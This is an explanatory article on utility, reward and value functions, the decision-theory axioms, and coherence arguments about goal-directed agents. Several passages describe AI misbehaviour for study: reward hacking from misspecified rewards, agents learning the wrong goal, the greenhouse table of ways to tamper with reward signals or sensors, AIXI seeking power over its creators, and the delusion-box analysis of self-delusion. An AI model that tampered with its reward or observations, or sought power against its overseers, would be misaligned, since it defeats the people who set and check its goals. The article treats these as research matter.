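# Utility functions as descriptions of an agent's goals, and why the goals they encode can be unrecognisable to people

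## What utility, reward and value functions are

A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, and an agent that follows it picks the action whose outcomes have the highest average number. Economists and decision theorists use utility functions to describe the choices of people and firms. Researchers in artificial intelligence use them to state what a machine is for, or to describe what an existing machine tends to bring about. The definition doesn't limit which outcomes get high numbers. A function that counts paperclips is as valid as one that measures human health, and a function can rank outcomes by a formula that matches nothing any person has wanted.

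The related terms "reward function" and "value function" come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical signal. Writers often mix up utility, reward and value functions. *Distinctions when discussing utility functions*, a post from the research group QURI, notes that some people use "utility function" to mean what a person ultimately cares about, that others use it to mean how much people prefer one product to another, and that programs use such functions for optimisation. Even the lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) blur the terms by describing a chess player's utility function as a mapping from board states to reward. This does no harm in chess, where reward arrives only once, at the end, so the total for a game equals the number for its last position, but in most other settings the functions differ.

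### Agents, preferences and utility

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and picks actions. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives exact definitions of the related terms. A history is a sequence of alternating observations and actions. A policy is the agent's rule for picking actions, which takes the history so far and the newest observation and returns a probability for each action. The policy and the environment together determine how likely each history is. Choosing a policy therefore means choosing a lottery, which is a set of outcomes, each with a stated probability.

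In a preference relation, A ⪰ B means that the agent ranks option A at least as high as option B. A utility function u assigns numbers to the options so that u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ⪰ B, and so that the utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. Such a function exists only if the preferences satisfy certain consistency axioms. Multiplying every utility by the same positive constant, or adding the same constant to each, leaves the preferences unchanged, so a utility of 7 means nothing on its own. The relative sizes of the gaps between the utilities of outcomes determine which lotteries the agent accepts.

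Bowling and colleagues also distinguish between an agent that holds the preferences itself and a designer who holds them and wants a separate agent to pursue them. Anyone who trains a machine is in the designer's position, and has to keep track of both their own preference ordering and whatever ordering the agent's behaviour comes to follow.

### A corridor of three cells

A reward function gives a number to each step of an agent's interaction with its environment. For example, suppose an agent moves along a corridor of three cells, A, B and C. At each step it can stay where it is or move one cell to the right. It earns a reward of 1 for arriving at C, which ends the run, and 0 for every other step. The discount is 0.9, so a reward one step later counts for 0.9 of its size, and a reward two steps later for 0.81.

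A value function gives the expected sum of future, usually discounted, reward from a given state under a given policy. If the policy is "always move right", the next step from B earns 1, so V(B) = 1. The next step from A earns nothing and leads to B, so V(A) = 0 + 0.9 × V(B) = 0.9. If the agent instead tosses a fair coin at every step to decide between staying and moving, the reward function is unchanged but the values fall. V(B) now satisfies V(B) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × V(B), which gives about 0.91, and V(A) drops to about 0.74.

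| Cell | Reward on arrival | Value, always moving right | Value, tossing a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.9 | 0.74 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.91 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A value function predicts future reward, so it can give a high value to a state that is only a means to reward. In the corridor, B has the highest value, although reaching it gives no reward. Reaching C gives the only reward, but C's value is 0 because the run ends there and no reward can follow.

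This agent's utility function ranks whole runs. A run from A that arrives at C on step n has utility 0.9 to the power n − 1, so the direct run has utility 0.9 and a run with one extra step has utility 0.81. A run that never arrives has utility 0. The function also ranks gambles. An even chance between the direct run and never arriving has utility 0.45, so the agent prefers this gamble to a certain arrival on step nine (0.43), but not to a certain arrival on step eight (0.48).

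One can sometimes convert utility into reward. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a step as the increase in utility from adding that step to the history, u(history with the step) − u(history without it). Computing this reward may require remembering the whole history. If the preferences also satisfy a condition on how delay affects them, there is a simpler reward that depends only on the latest step. The utility of a history then equals the reward of its first step plus the discount times the utility of the rest. The corridor fits this form, since 0.9 = 0 + 0.9 × 1.

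Other ways of converting utility into rewards can fail. *Utility versus Reward function* considers an agent with two actions whose utility is positive only if it never takes the second. Suppose the designer derives rewards from the utility expected under a fixed policy that always takes the second action. The expected utility is then always zero, so every reward is zero and the rewards don't distinguish the run with the highest utility from any other.

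### Where each function sits in a system

In a standard reinforcement-learning set-up, the environment's program computes the reward, and a learning algorithm uses it to adjust the policy. Many algorithms also learn to estimate value, because a forecast of future reward can guide learning before the reward arrives. The system need not contain a utility function.

The policy does not use the reward when it acts. Mikulik (2019), in *Utility ≠ Reward*, points out that the algorithm uses reward only between actions, to change the policy, so if the reward function is deleted after training, the agent behaves exactly as before. Mikulik infers that the reward cannot be the policy's objective, since nothing can pursue what it has no direct access to. *Reward is not the optimization target* predicts that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value their reward signal primarily and for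 its own sake. On this view, reward strengthens some computations inside the network, such as recognising rubbish and moving towards it, and does not give the network a measure of how good an outcome is. Mikulik's argument is sound for the reward signal itself, but a policy could still learn to predict what earns reward and choose its actions using that prediction. The argument alone therefore cannot establish which goal a given training run will produce.

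*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the "target states", which the learned policy leads the agent to pursue, from the "success metric", which is the output of the reward function. In the corridor, the goal is C by either notion.

Language models, which are neural networks trained to continue text, rarely have an environment that can reward them for a good answer. Developers therefore train a reward model, a neural network that learns from human comparisons to score outputs. Its scores then serve as the reward when they train another model. In the usual construction, which Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a small added layer turns the last internal state of a language model into a single score r. For each prompt, the training data contain one answer that a person chose and one that the person rejected. Training raises the probability that the model assigns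 to that choice, σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 for the chosen answer gives 73%. The score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer wants.

A model's name doesn't always show whether it estimates reward or value. Lambert also describes "outcome reward models", which estimate at each token (a word or piece of a word) how likely the whole answer is to be correct. By the definition above, these models estimate value.

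Value estimates can also form inside a network without a designer putting them there. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained small probes to predict from a model's internal state whether its answer would be correct, and found that the probes could do this using under 1% of the neurons in a layer. Setting the top 1% to zero in a single early layer cut one model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Zeroing random neurons had little effect. Xu and colleagues call this causal evidence preliminary, partly because the neurons they picked may overlap with those with unusually large activations.

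Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found a direction in the activations of Qwen3-8B, an open language model, that tracks whether the model's current approach is likely to succeed. Pushing activations up along this axis made the model backtrack less often in its reasoning, and pushing them down made it backtrack more. They then trained 50 copies of the model, each to pick one particular word from lists. After training, that word scored highest on the axis in 36.2% of trials, up from 21%, when it appeared in the model's own answer. The share did not rise in the same way when the word appeared in the user's message, and raising an option's score there did not make the model choose it more often. So the axis measures expected success and is a poor measure of how desirable a thing is. Treating it as the model's utility function would be the same mistake as concluding from V(B)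 = 1 that the agent wants to be in B.

### Four ways to encode an unrecognisable goal

A goal is unrecognisable to people when they can't describe it accurately in their own terms, or can do so only at far greater length than in the agent's terms. A function can encode such a goal in four ways, and may combine several of them.

A reward function can reward a means to the goal as well as the goal itself. Suppose a designer notices that B is a good place to be and adds a reward b for every step that ends there. Staying in B forever now earns b + 0.9b + 0.81b + … = 10b, while moving on to C earns 1. The agent will therefore stay in B forever if b is above 0.1.

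Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove a more general version for a loop of three states. The agent waits in a common state with reward 0, passes through an intermediate state with reward −1, reaches a state with reward M, and returns to the start. If M is 100 and the agent has a 1% chance per step of leaving the common state, going round the loop earns an average of about 0.97 per step. Suppose a faulty reward function gives 5 in the intermediate state. The best policy under that function is to stay there permanently, which earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues show that any fixed degree of mixing, however slight, has this result once M is large enough and the wait is long enough.

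Reward functions learned from people are prone to the same mixing. Someone who compares two short clips of behaviour judges partly by what will probably happen next, but the standard fitting method assumes they judge only what the clips show. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to get a key. Marklund and colleagues cite a case in which an agent trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there. It would be wrong to say that this agent wants the key, and hardly better to say that it likes ladders.

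Other functions depend on quantities that people have no word for. A reward model's score is a weighted sum of the many numbers in a network's last internal state. Training makes those numbers useful for telling chosen answers from rejected ones, but it doesn't require any of them to match a quality with a name, such as kindness or accuracy. A short formula in those numbers could take pages of exceptions to describe in English. This is possible but not necessarily common. The direction that Jiang and colleagues found, for example, can be described fairly plainly in words.

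A goal made of familiar things can be just as hard to recognise if it weights them in unfamiliar proportions. If the corridor's discount is changed from 0.9 to 0.1, and a button in A pays 0.11 and ends the run, walking to C is worth only 0.1 from A. The agent therefore presses the button, giving up a payment about nine times as large to save one step. A person who knew only that the agent cared about a prize and a delay would predict the wrong choice. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of the values it intends for its Claude models, gives a realistic case. A model that learns always to recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when this does not serve the person, might come to care more about covering itself than about the person's needs. Plenty of people care about both, but the model would give them strange weights.

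Finally, a function can rank ordinary outcomes as people do but rank extreme ones differently. In Van Roy's example, King Midas wishes that everything he touches would turn to gold. The wish matches his preferences when he touches stones, but not when he touches his food or his daughter. In Mikulik's thought experiment, an agent learns to solve mazes in which the exit door is always red. In new mazes with blue doors and red objects, it might skilfully go to the red objects. "Reach the door" and "reach red things" ranked outcomes the same way in every training maze, so a perfect training score is no evidence for one over the other.

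### Written, learned and attributed functions

Some utility functions are written out as program text. Van Roy writes one for chess in a single line, assigning 1 to each winning position, −1 to each losing one and 0 to every other. The queen has no separate value because keeping it matters only as a means to winning. Anyone can read and check such a function, although they can't tell from it how a strong player will win. Van Roy doubts that people can write an accurate one for complex domains, where the number of states may be infinite.

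A learned function is a computation that training has produced inside a network, without anyone choosing the individual weights. Reward models are learned functions, and so would be any goal that a policy represents internally. Researchers can run a reward model on any input and record the score, but they must locate a goal inside a policy before they can test it this way.

An attributed function exists only in an observer's summary of the agent's behaviour. Imagine an agent in a corridor whose entire program is a table with two entries, "in A, move right" and "in B, move right". It computes no utilities, but an observer can predict every move by assuming that it maximises the discounted chance of reaching C. A discount of 0.5 predicts the moves equally well, as does a function that rewards each move to the right. The good fit is no reason to expect that the agent would turn round if someone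 put the prize at the other end. Mikulik makes the same point with a bottle cap, which people have heavily optimised for a purpose but which pursues nothing.

Today's language models contain no line of code that states their goals. The program that runs one turns text into numbers, passes them through layers of learned weights and produces a probability for each possible next token. The training program does have a line that computes the quantity training reduces. In Lambert's example for a reward model, that line takes the difference between the scores of a chosen and a rejected answer, then applies the logistic function and a logarithm. It has no term for honesty or harm, and it isn't used when the finished model answers a question. Anthropic describes the values it intends for Claude in a document that it uses in training, but Askell and colleagues warn that Claude's behaviour "might not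 always reflect the constitution's ideals". A user's prompt can also state a task plainly, but how the model responds depends on its weights. Any claim about a language model's own goals is therefore about a learned function or one attributed to the model, and the evidence has to come from the model's internals or its behaviour.

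## Deciding whether a goal can be written as a utility function

Some goals cannot be written as a utility function. Whether a goal can be depends on the pattern of preferences behind it. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which patterns a utility function can represent. People who write utility functions usually start from their theorem, as do people who argue that an advanced agent must have one.

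### The four axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences over lotteries match the expected value of some utility function if and only if they satisfy four axioms. In the table, pA + (1 − p)C is the lottery that leads to A with probability p and to C otherwise.

| Axiom | Condition | Preferences that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any A and B, A ⪰ B or B ⪰ A, or both | Having no view on how justice compares with mercy |
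| Transitivity | If A ⪰ B and B ⪰ C, then A ⪰ C | Preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea |
| Independence | A ⪰ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ⪰ pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1 | Preferring an apple to a banana, but not a chance of an apple to the same chance of a banana |
| Continuity | If A ⪰ B ⪰ C, some p makes pA + (1 − p)C exactly as good as B | Refusing any risk to safety, however small, for any gain in speed |

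Completeness allows an agent to find an apple exactly as good as a banana, but it rules out having no attitude towards the pair. Bowling and colleagues illustrate independence with two coins that have the same chance of landing heads. One gives an apple on heads, the other gives a banana on heads, and both give chocolate on tails. Anyone who prefers apples to bananas should pick the apple coin whatever the chance of heads, because the result on tails is the same for both coins.

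*Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which tests language models against the four axioms, notes that continuity rules out lexicographic preferences. These rank options by one quality and use a second only to break ties, just as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and uses the second only when the first letters match. An agent that puts safety before speed in this way will reject any time saving, however large, if it adds even a one-in-a-billion chance of an accident.

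### Assigning the numbers

Suppose a parcel can arrive on time, arrive a day late, or burn. The designer gives the worst outcome, burning, a utility of 0 and the best, arriving on time, a utility of 1. To find the utility of arriving a day late, she compares a guaranteed late delivery with a gamble that delivers the parcel on time with probability p and otherwise burns it. She prefers the late delivery at p = 0.5 and the gamble at p = 0.9. If she is indifferent at p = 0.8, a late delivery has utility 0.8. Bowling and colleagues automate this with a search that halves the remaining range at each comparison, so ten comparisons fix the number to within 0.001.

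This procedure uses all four axioms. Completeness guarantees an answer to every comparison, and continuity guarantees that a break-even point exists. Independence lets the designer replace "a day late" in any larger lottery with the equally good gamble. An even chance of "on time" or "a day late" then becomes a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 chance of "on time" and a 0.1 chance of burning. Every lottery reduces this way to a single chance of the best outcome. Transitivity lets the designer rank all lotteries by that chance, which is their expected utility.

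The 0 and the 1 are conventions. Any other function for the same preferences has the form a + bu, with b positive, so the designer could instead assign −50 to burning and 200 to on-time delivery. A late delivery would then get 150, which is still four-fifths of the way from the lower value to the higher one.

People often compare outcomes in ways that no single utility function fits. Bowling and colleagues respond to evidence of human irrationality by arguing that stating a goal is different from pursuing it well. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but a designer who answers inconsistently will still get different utilities depending on which comparisons she makes.

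### Goals that unfold in time

A designer who has a utility for each whole history must still work out what to reward at each step. Much of reinforcement learning assumes that a suitable reward signal exists. Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, stated this assumption in 2004 as the reward hypothesis: "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. Bowling and colleagues set out to find the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds.

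Their Markov Reward Theorem covers rewards that depend only on the latest step, which researchers call Markov rewards. Let t·h stand for the history that begins with step t and continues with h. Preferences satisfy the four axioms and a fifth if and only if there are a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t), between 0 and 1, such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

and the empty history has utility 0. The discount may differ from step to step, and a discount of 0 makes everything after that step irrelevant. Bowling and colleagues have also published a version of the proof for the proof checker Lean.

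The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, requires that putting the same step t before two histories, A and B, multiplies the gap between their utilities by γ(t). This shrinks the gap unless γ(t) is 1. When γ(t) is 1, an even chance of t·A or B must be as good as an even chance of t·B or A. The agent has the same chance of going through t in both lotteries, and it doesn't mind which history t delays.

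Rewards leave the designer less freedom than utilities do. Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant doesn't change the goal, but adding a constant to each step's reward can, because the constant is added more times in longer runs. In the corridor of three cells, adding 1 to every step's reward makes staying in A forever worth 10, while walking straight to C is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8.

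A simple goal that breaks the fifth axiom is "visit the charger exactly once". Let a robot's history have utility 1 if it contains one visit and 0 otherwise. A history h₁ with one visit is better than a history h₀ with none. Now put a visit, v, in front of both. The history v·h₁ contains two visits and has utility 0, while v·h₀ contains one and has utility 1, so the ranking has reversed. The recursion would require

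u(v·h₁) − u(v·h₀) = γ(v) × (u(h₁) − u(h₀)), or −1 = γ(v) × 1.

The discount would have to be −1, which the theorem doesn't allow. Even if it did, the utility function would encode the wrong goal. With r(v) = 1 and γ(v) = −1, a history of three visits would have utility 1 − 0 = 1, as would a history with any other odd number of visits. Designers can quickly test a goal by checking whether adding the same first step to two histories can reverse their ranking. If it can, no Markov reward expresses the goal.

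Letting the reward depend on the whole history fixes this. The reward for each step is then the change in utility that the step brings, so the robot gets 1 for its first visit, −1 for its second and 0 for every other step. Any preferences that satisfy the original four axioms can be represented by a reward of this kind, so the reward hypothesis follows from those axioms alone if rewards may depend on the whole history.

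Some goals need much more memory than others. For the charger, a counter with three settings (none, one, more than one) is enough, and once the robot can observe the counter, its reward again depends only on the latest step. But "Never take the same route twice" requires a record of every route so far, and Bowling and colleagues warn that an agent or observer with limited resources may be unable to compute such a reward at all. Giving up Markov rewards also has a practical disadvantage. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, point out that Markov rewards suit dynamic programming, a family of methods that finds good actions by working backwards from later states, and therefore suit most existing algorithms.

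Abel and Ho also describe a 2021 theorem about designers who only sort policies into good and bad. In any finite environment of the standard kind, there is at least one way to sort the policies for which no Markov reward gives every good policy a higher value than every bad one. Suppose a robot passes through two rooms and should turn left in one and right in the other, in either order. The better turn in the second room depends on which way the robot turned in the first, so no Markov reward can express this goal, for the same reason as with the charger. In another counterexample from the same work, the good and bad policies differ only in a state that neither reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude that case from their account of goals because both policies produce identical histories.

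### Limits, risk and several aims

Memory doesn't rescue every goal. Some break the original axioms, and then no utility function fits even over whole histories.

Goals that set a limit on an average are common, and they can violate independence. Imagine a taxi company that wants the highest expected earnings, provided that the expected safety score isn't negative. Route A earns 1 and scores 0. Route B earns 2 but scores −1, which breaks the limit, so the company prefers A. Now let a coin decide whether the taxi drives the chosen route or route C, which earns 0 and scores 1. Choosing A gives average earnings of 0.5 and an average score of 0.5. Choosing B gives average earnings of 1 and an average score of 0, which meets the limit, so the company now prefers B. This violates independence, which requires that mixing the same alternative into both options leave their ranking unchanged. Designers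 often replace such a limit with a weighted sum, here the earnings plus w times the safety score. No weight works in this example, because preferring A without the coin requires a w above 1 and preferring B with the coin requires a w below 1. Bowling and colleagues use an example with this structure to show that constrained problems can violate independence, and a similar one to show that they can violate continuity.

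Aversion to risk can also prevent a goal from being written as a utility function. In another of Bowling and colleagues' cases, an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the designer subtracts more than twice the variance from the expected total, the best policy is to choose whichever reward the agent didn't get the first time, so that the total is always 1. The agent has to remember the first reward to do this. Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to the fifth axiom and suggest a richer state as the remedy. A richer state lets the agent remember the first reward, but the penalty also violates the independence axiom. With a penalty of three times the variance, a coin toss between 0 and 1 is worth 0.5 − 3 × 0.25 = −0.25, so the designer prefers a certain 0 to an even chance of 0 or 1, despite preferring 1 to 0.

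Many people have preferences of this sort in a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. They prefer a certain million to a lottery with an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The two choices differ only in an 89% chance that both options share, which yields a million in the first choice and nothing in the second, so this combination of preferences violates independence. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) cites the Allais paradox as a reason why a reward function can't encode every risk-sensitive goal.

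A single utility function can cover several aims if the designer fixes the trade-offs between them. A taxi's, for example, can balance safety, punctuality and energy use. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts that the same is true of animals, which have separate drives such as hunger and thirst. A fixed formula can combine the drives into one number, and if their weights vary with circumstances, the state can include those circumstances. The paper says the difficulty comes from drives that act as minimum standards to meet, which it argues violate the independence axiom.

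### Options that an agent can't compare

Critics attack the completeness axiom most. Robert Aumann, who developed a utility theory without it in 1962, called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. Abel and colleagues suggest that there may be no common measure for values such as happiness and justice, or for experiences such as a walk on the beach and breakfast. A designer who writes a reward function still has to put such things on one scale.

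The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that an agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. His test is to improve one option slightly. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot once it contains an extra dollar. But someone offered a Fabergé egg or their long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and still have none when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. The usual argument against such gaps is that an agent has to choose something, and that its choices then reveal either a preference or a tie. However, a person may pick at random whether they have a gap or a tie, so a single choice can't distinguish the two.

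A set of utility functions can represent preferences with gaps. Suppose one function gives the egg 10 and the album 5, and another gives the egg 5 and the album 10. The agent prefers one option to another only if every function in the set scores it higher. Adding a dollar to the egg raises its score slightly in both functions, but the second still scores the album higher, so the gap remains. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) derives a representation of this type, in which the set of functions may be infinite.

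Standard training methods don't allow for such gaps, because a reward model gives each answer a single score, which makes its ranking of answers complete. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for designing machines with incomplete preferences. It objects that the people who supply the comparisons usually have to pick one answer and can't reply that the two are incomparable. If they split evenly, the model learns roughly equal scores. A slight improvement to one answer will then give it the higher score, even though the people may have found the two impossible to compare.

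Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, reaches a stronger conclusion from population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people in them. He argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should have no utility function in the strict sense. His evidence is a group of theorems, several of them by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, in which plausible principles lead in a circle. One runs as follows, with invented welfare numbers:

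1. Start with a million people at welfare 100. Raise them all to 101 and add a vast number of people at welfare 1. The result is no worse, since everyone who was there before gains and the new lives are worth living.
2. Replace that population with an equal one of the same size, with everyone at welfare 2. If the number of added people is large enough, this is at least as good, because it removes the inequality.
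3. Raise everyone to welfare 3. This is better.
4. A vast population at welfare 3 is therefore better than a million people at 100. But another principle holds that some population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living, and the same steps can start from that population.

No complete and transitive ranking satisfies all four principles. Eckersley argues that training on human feedback doesn't avoid the problem, because people's pairwise choices contain the same conflict, and a network that outputs one score must still violate a principle in some cases.

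A utility function over populations is possible. Total welfare is one, and it ranks the vast population higher. But the theorems show that every such function violates at least one principle that many people hold. Eckersley considers it irresponsible to choose which principle to violate while people disagree so widely, and suggests an ordering that can leave some pairs uncertain. He also proves that at least two of the principles must then become uncertain, because if only one comparison in the circle were uncertain, the others would determine its answer by transitivity.

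The agent still has to act when its ordering doesn't rank the options. Eckersley lists doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random, searching for a clearly better option, treating the options as equal, and doing research to break the tie, and he concedes that none of these is ideal. In a hospital short of doctors, doing nothing is itself a choice about who gets treated. The case against completeness is convincing as a description of many people's values, but it doesn't settle how a designer should make the agent act when options are unranked.

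### The money-pump argument

Even if people's values often break the axioms, there might be a reason to expect advanced machines to satisfy them. One agent in the table prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. If it holds juice, it will pay a penny to swap it for coffee, another to swap the coffee for tea and a third to swap the tea for juice. It ends with the drink it started with and three pennies fewer. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson presents money pumps that he considers compelling against agents that violate completeness, transitivity or independence, and a weaker case for continuity.

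Writers on AI safety have often predicted that a sufficiently capable agent will come to maximise expected utility, arguing that it will not throw away things it values. Many of them have cited "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse by its own standards.

Thornley examined the theorems cited for the claim that agents must maximise expected utility or be open to avoidable losses, and found none that proves it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that preferences satisfying its axioms can be represented by a utility function. It doesn't show that an agent will satisfy those axioms, and it doesn't involve losses or exploitation. Dutch book arguments show that an agent can be led into a guaranteed loss, but they constrain its beliefs, not its preferences. The Complete Class Theorem connects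 avoidable losses with expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

The money pumps themselves rest on further assumptions. The pump against incomplete preferences starts with an agent that owns the egg and a dollar. The agent has a gap between these and the album, so it may swap them for the album. It also has a gap between the album and the egg alone, so it may then swap the album for the egg, which would leave it a dollar poorer for nothing. Thornley replies that the agent's preferences never forced it to make both swaps. It can follow the rule of never choosing an option strictly worse than one it has already turned down, so once it has given up the egg and the dollar, it keeps the album.

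Thornley shows that the rule protects the agent from every pump of this kind, and never makes it act against a preference, provided the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows in advance which trades are coming and can predict its own later choices. If the agent lacks that foresight, its losses may come from ignorance rather than a fault in its preferences. Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for the other axioms all assume completeness, so an agent with gaps in its preferences can resist them too.

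One objection is that the rule closes the gap in practice, because once the agent has turned down the egg with the dollar, it behaves exactly as if it preferred the album to the plain egg. This is true within that sequence of trades, but the same agent might take either the album or the plain egg if offered them without any earlier trades, so no fixed ranking of the two predicts its behaviour in both situations. Thornley's case against the theorems holds, but it doesn't show that trained agents will have gaps. A training process that scores every outcome with one number may well leave few of them.

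### A utility function for any behaviour

A ranking of whole histories could still describe the agent with the egg, because "took the album after turning down the egg with a dollar" and "took the album" count as different outcomes. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, shows in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that every policy maximises some utility function over histories. For any given policy, the function U(h, a) is 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The policy scores 1 at every step, so no other policy can do better.

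A robot that only twitches therefore maximises expected utility, because a utility function can assign 1 to exactly those twitches. Nobody can pump money out of it either. It hardly seems to have any preferences, so it makes no sense to ask what it has lost by its own standards. Shah concludes that describing an agent as maximising expected utility doesn't, without further assumptions, reveal whether it pursues a goal, seeks resources or resists being switched off. We therefore can't infer that a highly intelligent machine must be dangerous just because it maximises expected utility.

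AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) makes the weaker argument that an agent that already cares about some outcomes is under pressure to become more consistent, because inconsistent choices leave it with less of what it cares about. This is compatible with Shah's point because it assumes that the agent already has goals. Developers may make that assumption true themselves when they train an agent on the results of long tasks. Behaviour that keeps returning the agent to where it started tends to earn less reward, and training tends to remove it.

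The other way to give the claim content is to restrict which utility functions count, for example by restricting their domain. johnswentworth (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, considers values that depend only on the state of the world at a final time. This restriction excludes some behaviour. A utility function over whole histories can give the highest score to swapping drinks in a circle. But if only the final drink and the final number of pennies count, and more pennies are better with any given drink, no function makes all three of those swaps worthwhile.

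Without the condition about pennies, a function could give every final state the same number, which would make every policy optimal, including twitching. Restricting the domain therefore works only with an added claim about what the agent cares about, which is already a claim about its goals. The restriction also limits the goals designers can express. "Visit the charger exactly once" isn't a goal about the final state unless that state includes a record of the visits. Shah argues more generally that functions over snapshots of the world can't capture everything people care about.

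The other option is to limit the function's complexity. Shah himself allows that an agent with an explicitly represented utility function would probably be goal-directed, because such a function would have to be fairly simple. If a robot follows a random script of 1,000 left and right twitches, the function that rewards exactly this script takes about 1,000 binary digits to write down, as many as the script itself, so it explains nothing. By contrast, Van Roy's one-line function for chess, together with the rules, helps predict a strong player's moves in more positions than anyone could list.

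Even a simple utility function describes a goal only if it is shorter than a direct description of the agent's behaviour and still predicts what the agent does when circumstances change. A robot that twitches left forever fits a very short function, "1 for each left twitch", but "always twitch left" is just as short. Blocking the robot's motor would test the function's predictions. An agent that wanted as many twitches as possible would try to free the motor and protect its power supply, while a robot that merely twitches would do neither. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) similarly argues that any object maximises some function, but its behaviour will seem goal-directed to an observer who finds it useful to model the object that way.

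A limit on complexity also depends on the language used to describe the utility function. An unrecognisable goal may have a short description only in the agent's own terms. An observer who considers only functions with short English descriptions could therefore wrongly conclude that the agent has no goal, and class it with the twitching robot. To measure the goal's complexity fairly, the observer would need the terms the agent uses to represent the world.

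## Choosing what the utility function is defined over

A designer who knows that some utility function can express a goal must still decide what the function will rank. It can rank values of the agent's reward signal, its raw observations, states of its world model (its internal account of what exists and how it changes), or whole histories. If the goal is to keep a greenhouse warm enough for tomatoes, all four versions may give the same score on an ordinary day, but they allow the agent different shortcuts.

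| What the function ranks | In the greenhouse | How an agent could score well while the plants freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | The number a control program sends | Overwrite the number |
| Raw observations | The thermometer's readings | Heat the thermometer |
| World-model states | The air temperature in the agent's model | Rely on a model whose "air temperature" tracks something else |
| Whole histories | The full record of actions and readings | Any of these, depending on the formula |

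### The reward signal

The standard theoretical example of an agent that maximises a reward signal is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000 as an ideal general learner. No computer can run it, because it considers every program that might describe its surroundings. It chooses each action in four steps:

1. It keeps every program that would have produced all of its observations so far, given its actions.
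2. It gives each of these programs a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the program's length in binary digits, so shorter programs count for more.
3. It uses the weighted programs to predict the observations and rewards that would follow each available action, assuming that it will also choose the best action at every later step.
4. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

If only two programs remain, with lengths 10 and 12, the shorter one has four times the weight and therefore a probability of 0.8. An action that earns 1 under the shorter program and 0 under the longer one has an expected reward of 0.8.

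Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, write the value of taking action a after history h in a form equivalent to

v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) × [w × u(hao) + maxₐ′ v(haoa′)]

Here ρ(o | ha) is the probability of observing o next, w is the weight on that time step, and u is the utility function. For AIXI, u is only the latest reward. Predicted reward appears in the rule by which AIXI acts, so Mikulik's point that a trained policy has no access to its reward doesn't apply here. AIXI acts to get high numbers in its reward channel, and it will try to keep a greenhouse warm only while that is the best way to get them. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, add that this drive would arguably lead AIXI to seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it.

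### Raw observations and the delusion box

Ring and Orseau model an agent's control over its own inputs with a "delusion box", a device between the environment and the agent that can replace any observation with another. With each action, the agent both programs the box and acts in the environment. At first the box passes every observation through unchanged.

An agent that maximises reward will program the box to output the highest possible reward, 1, at every step. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if the box exists but goes unused. Trying the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, since no reward exceeds 1. The agent will therefore use the box once P > 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner. If r̄ is 0.5, the threshold is two-thirds, and if r̄ is 0.9, it is 91%. Ring and Orseau assume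 that exploration can make the agent as sure of the box as it needs to be, so a higher average reward without the box only delays its use.

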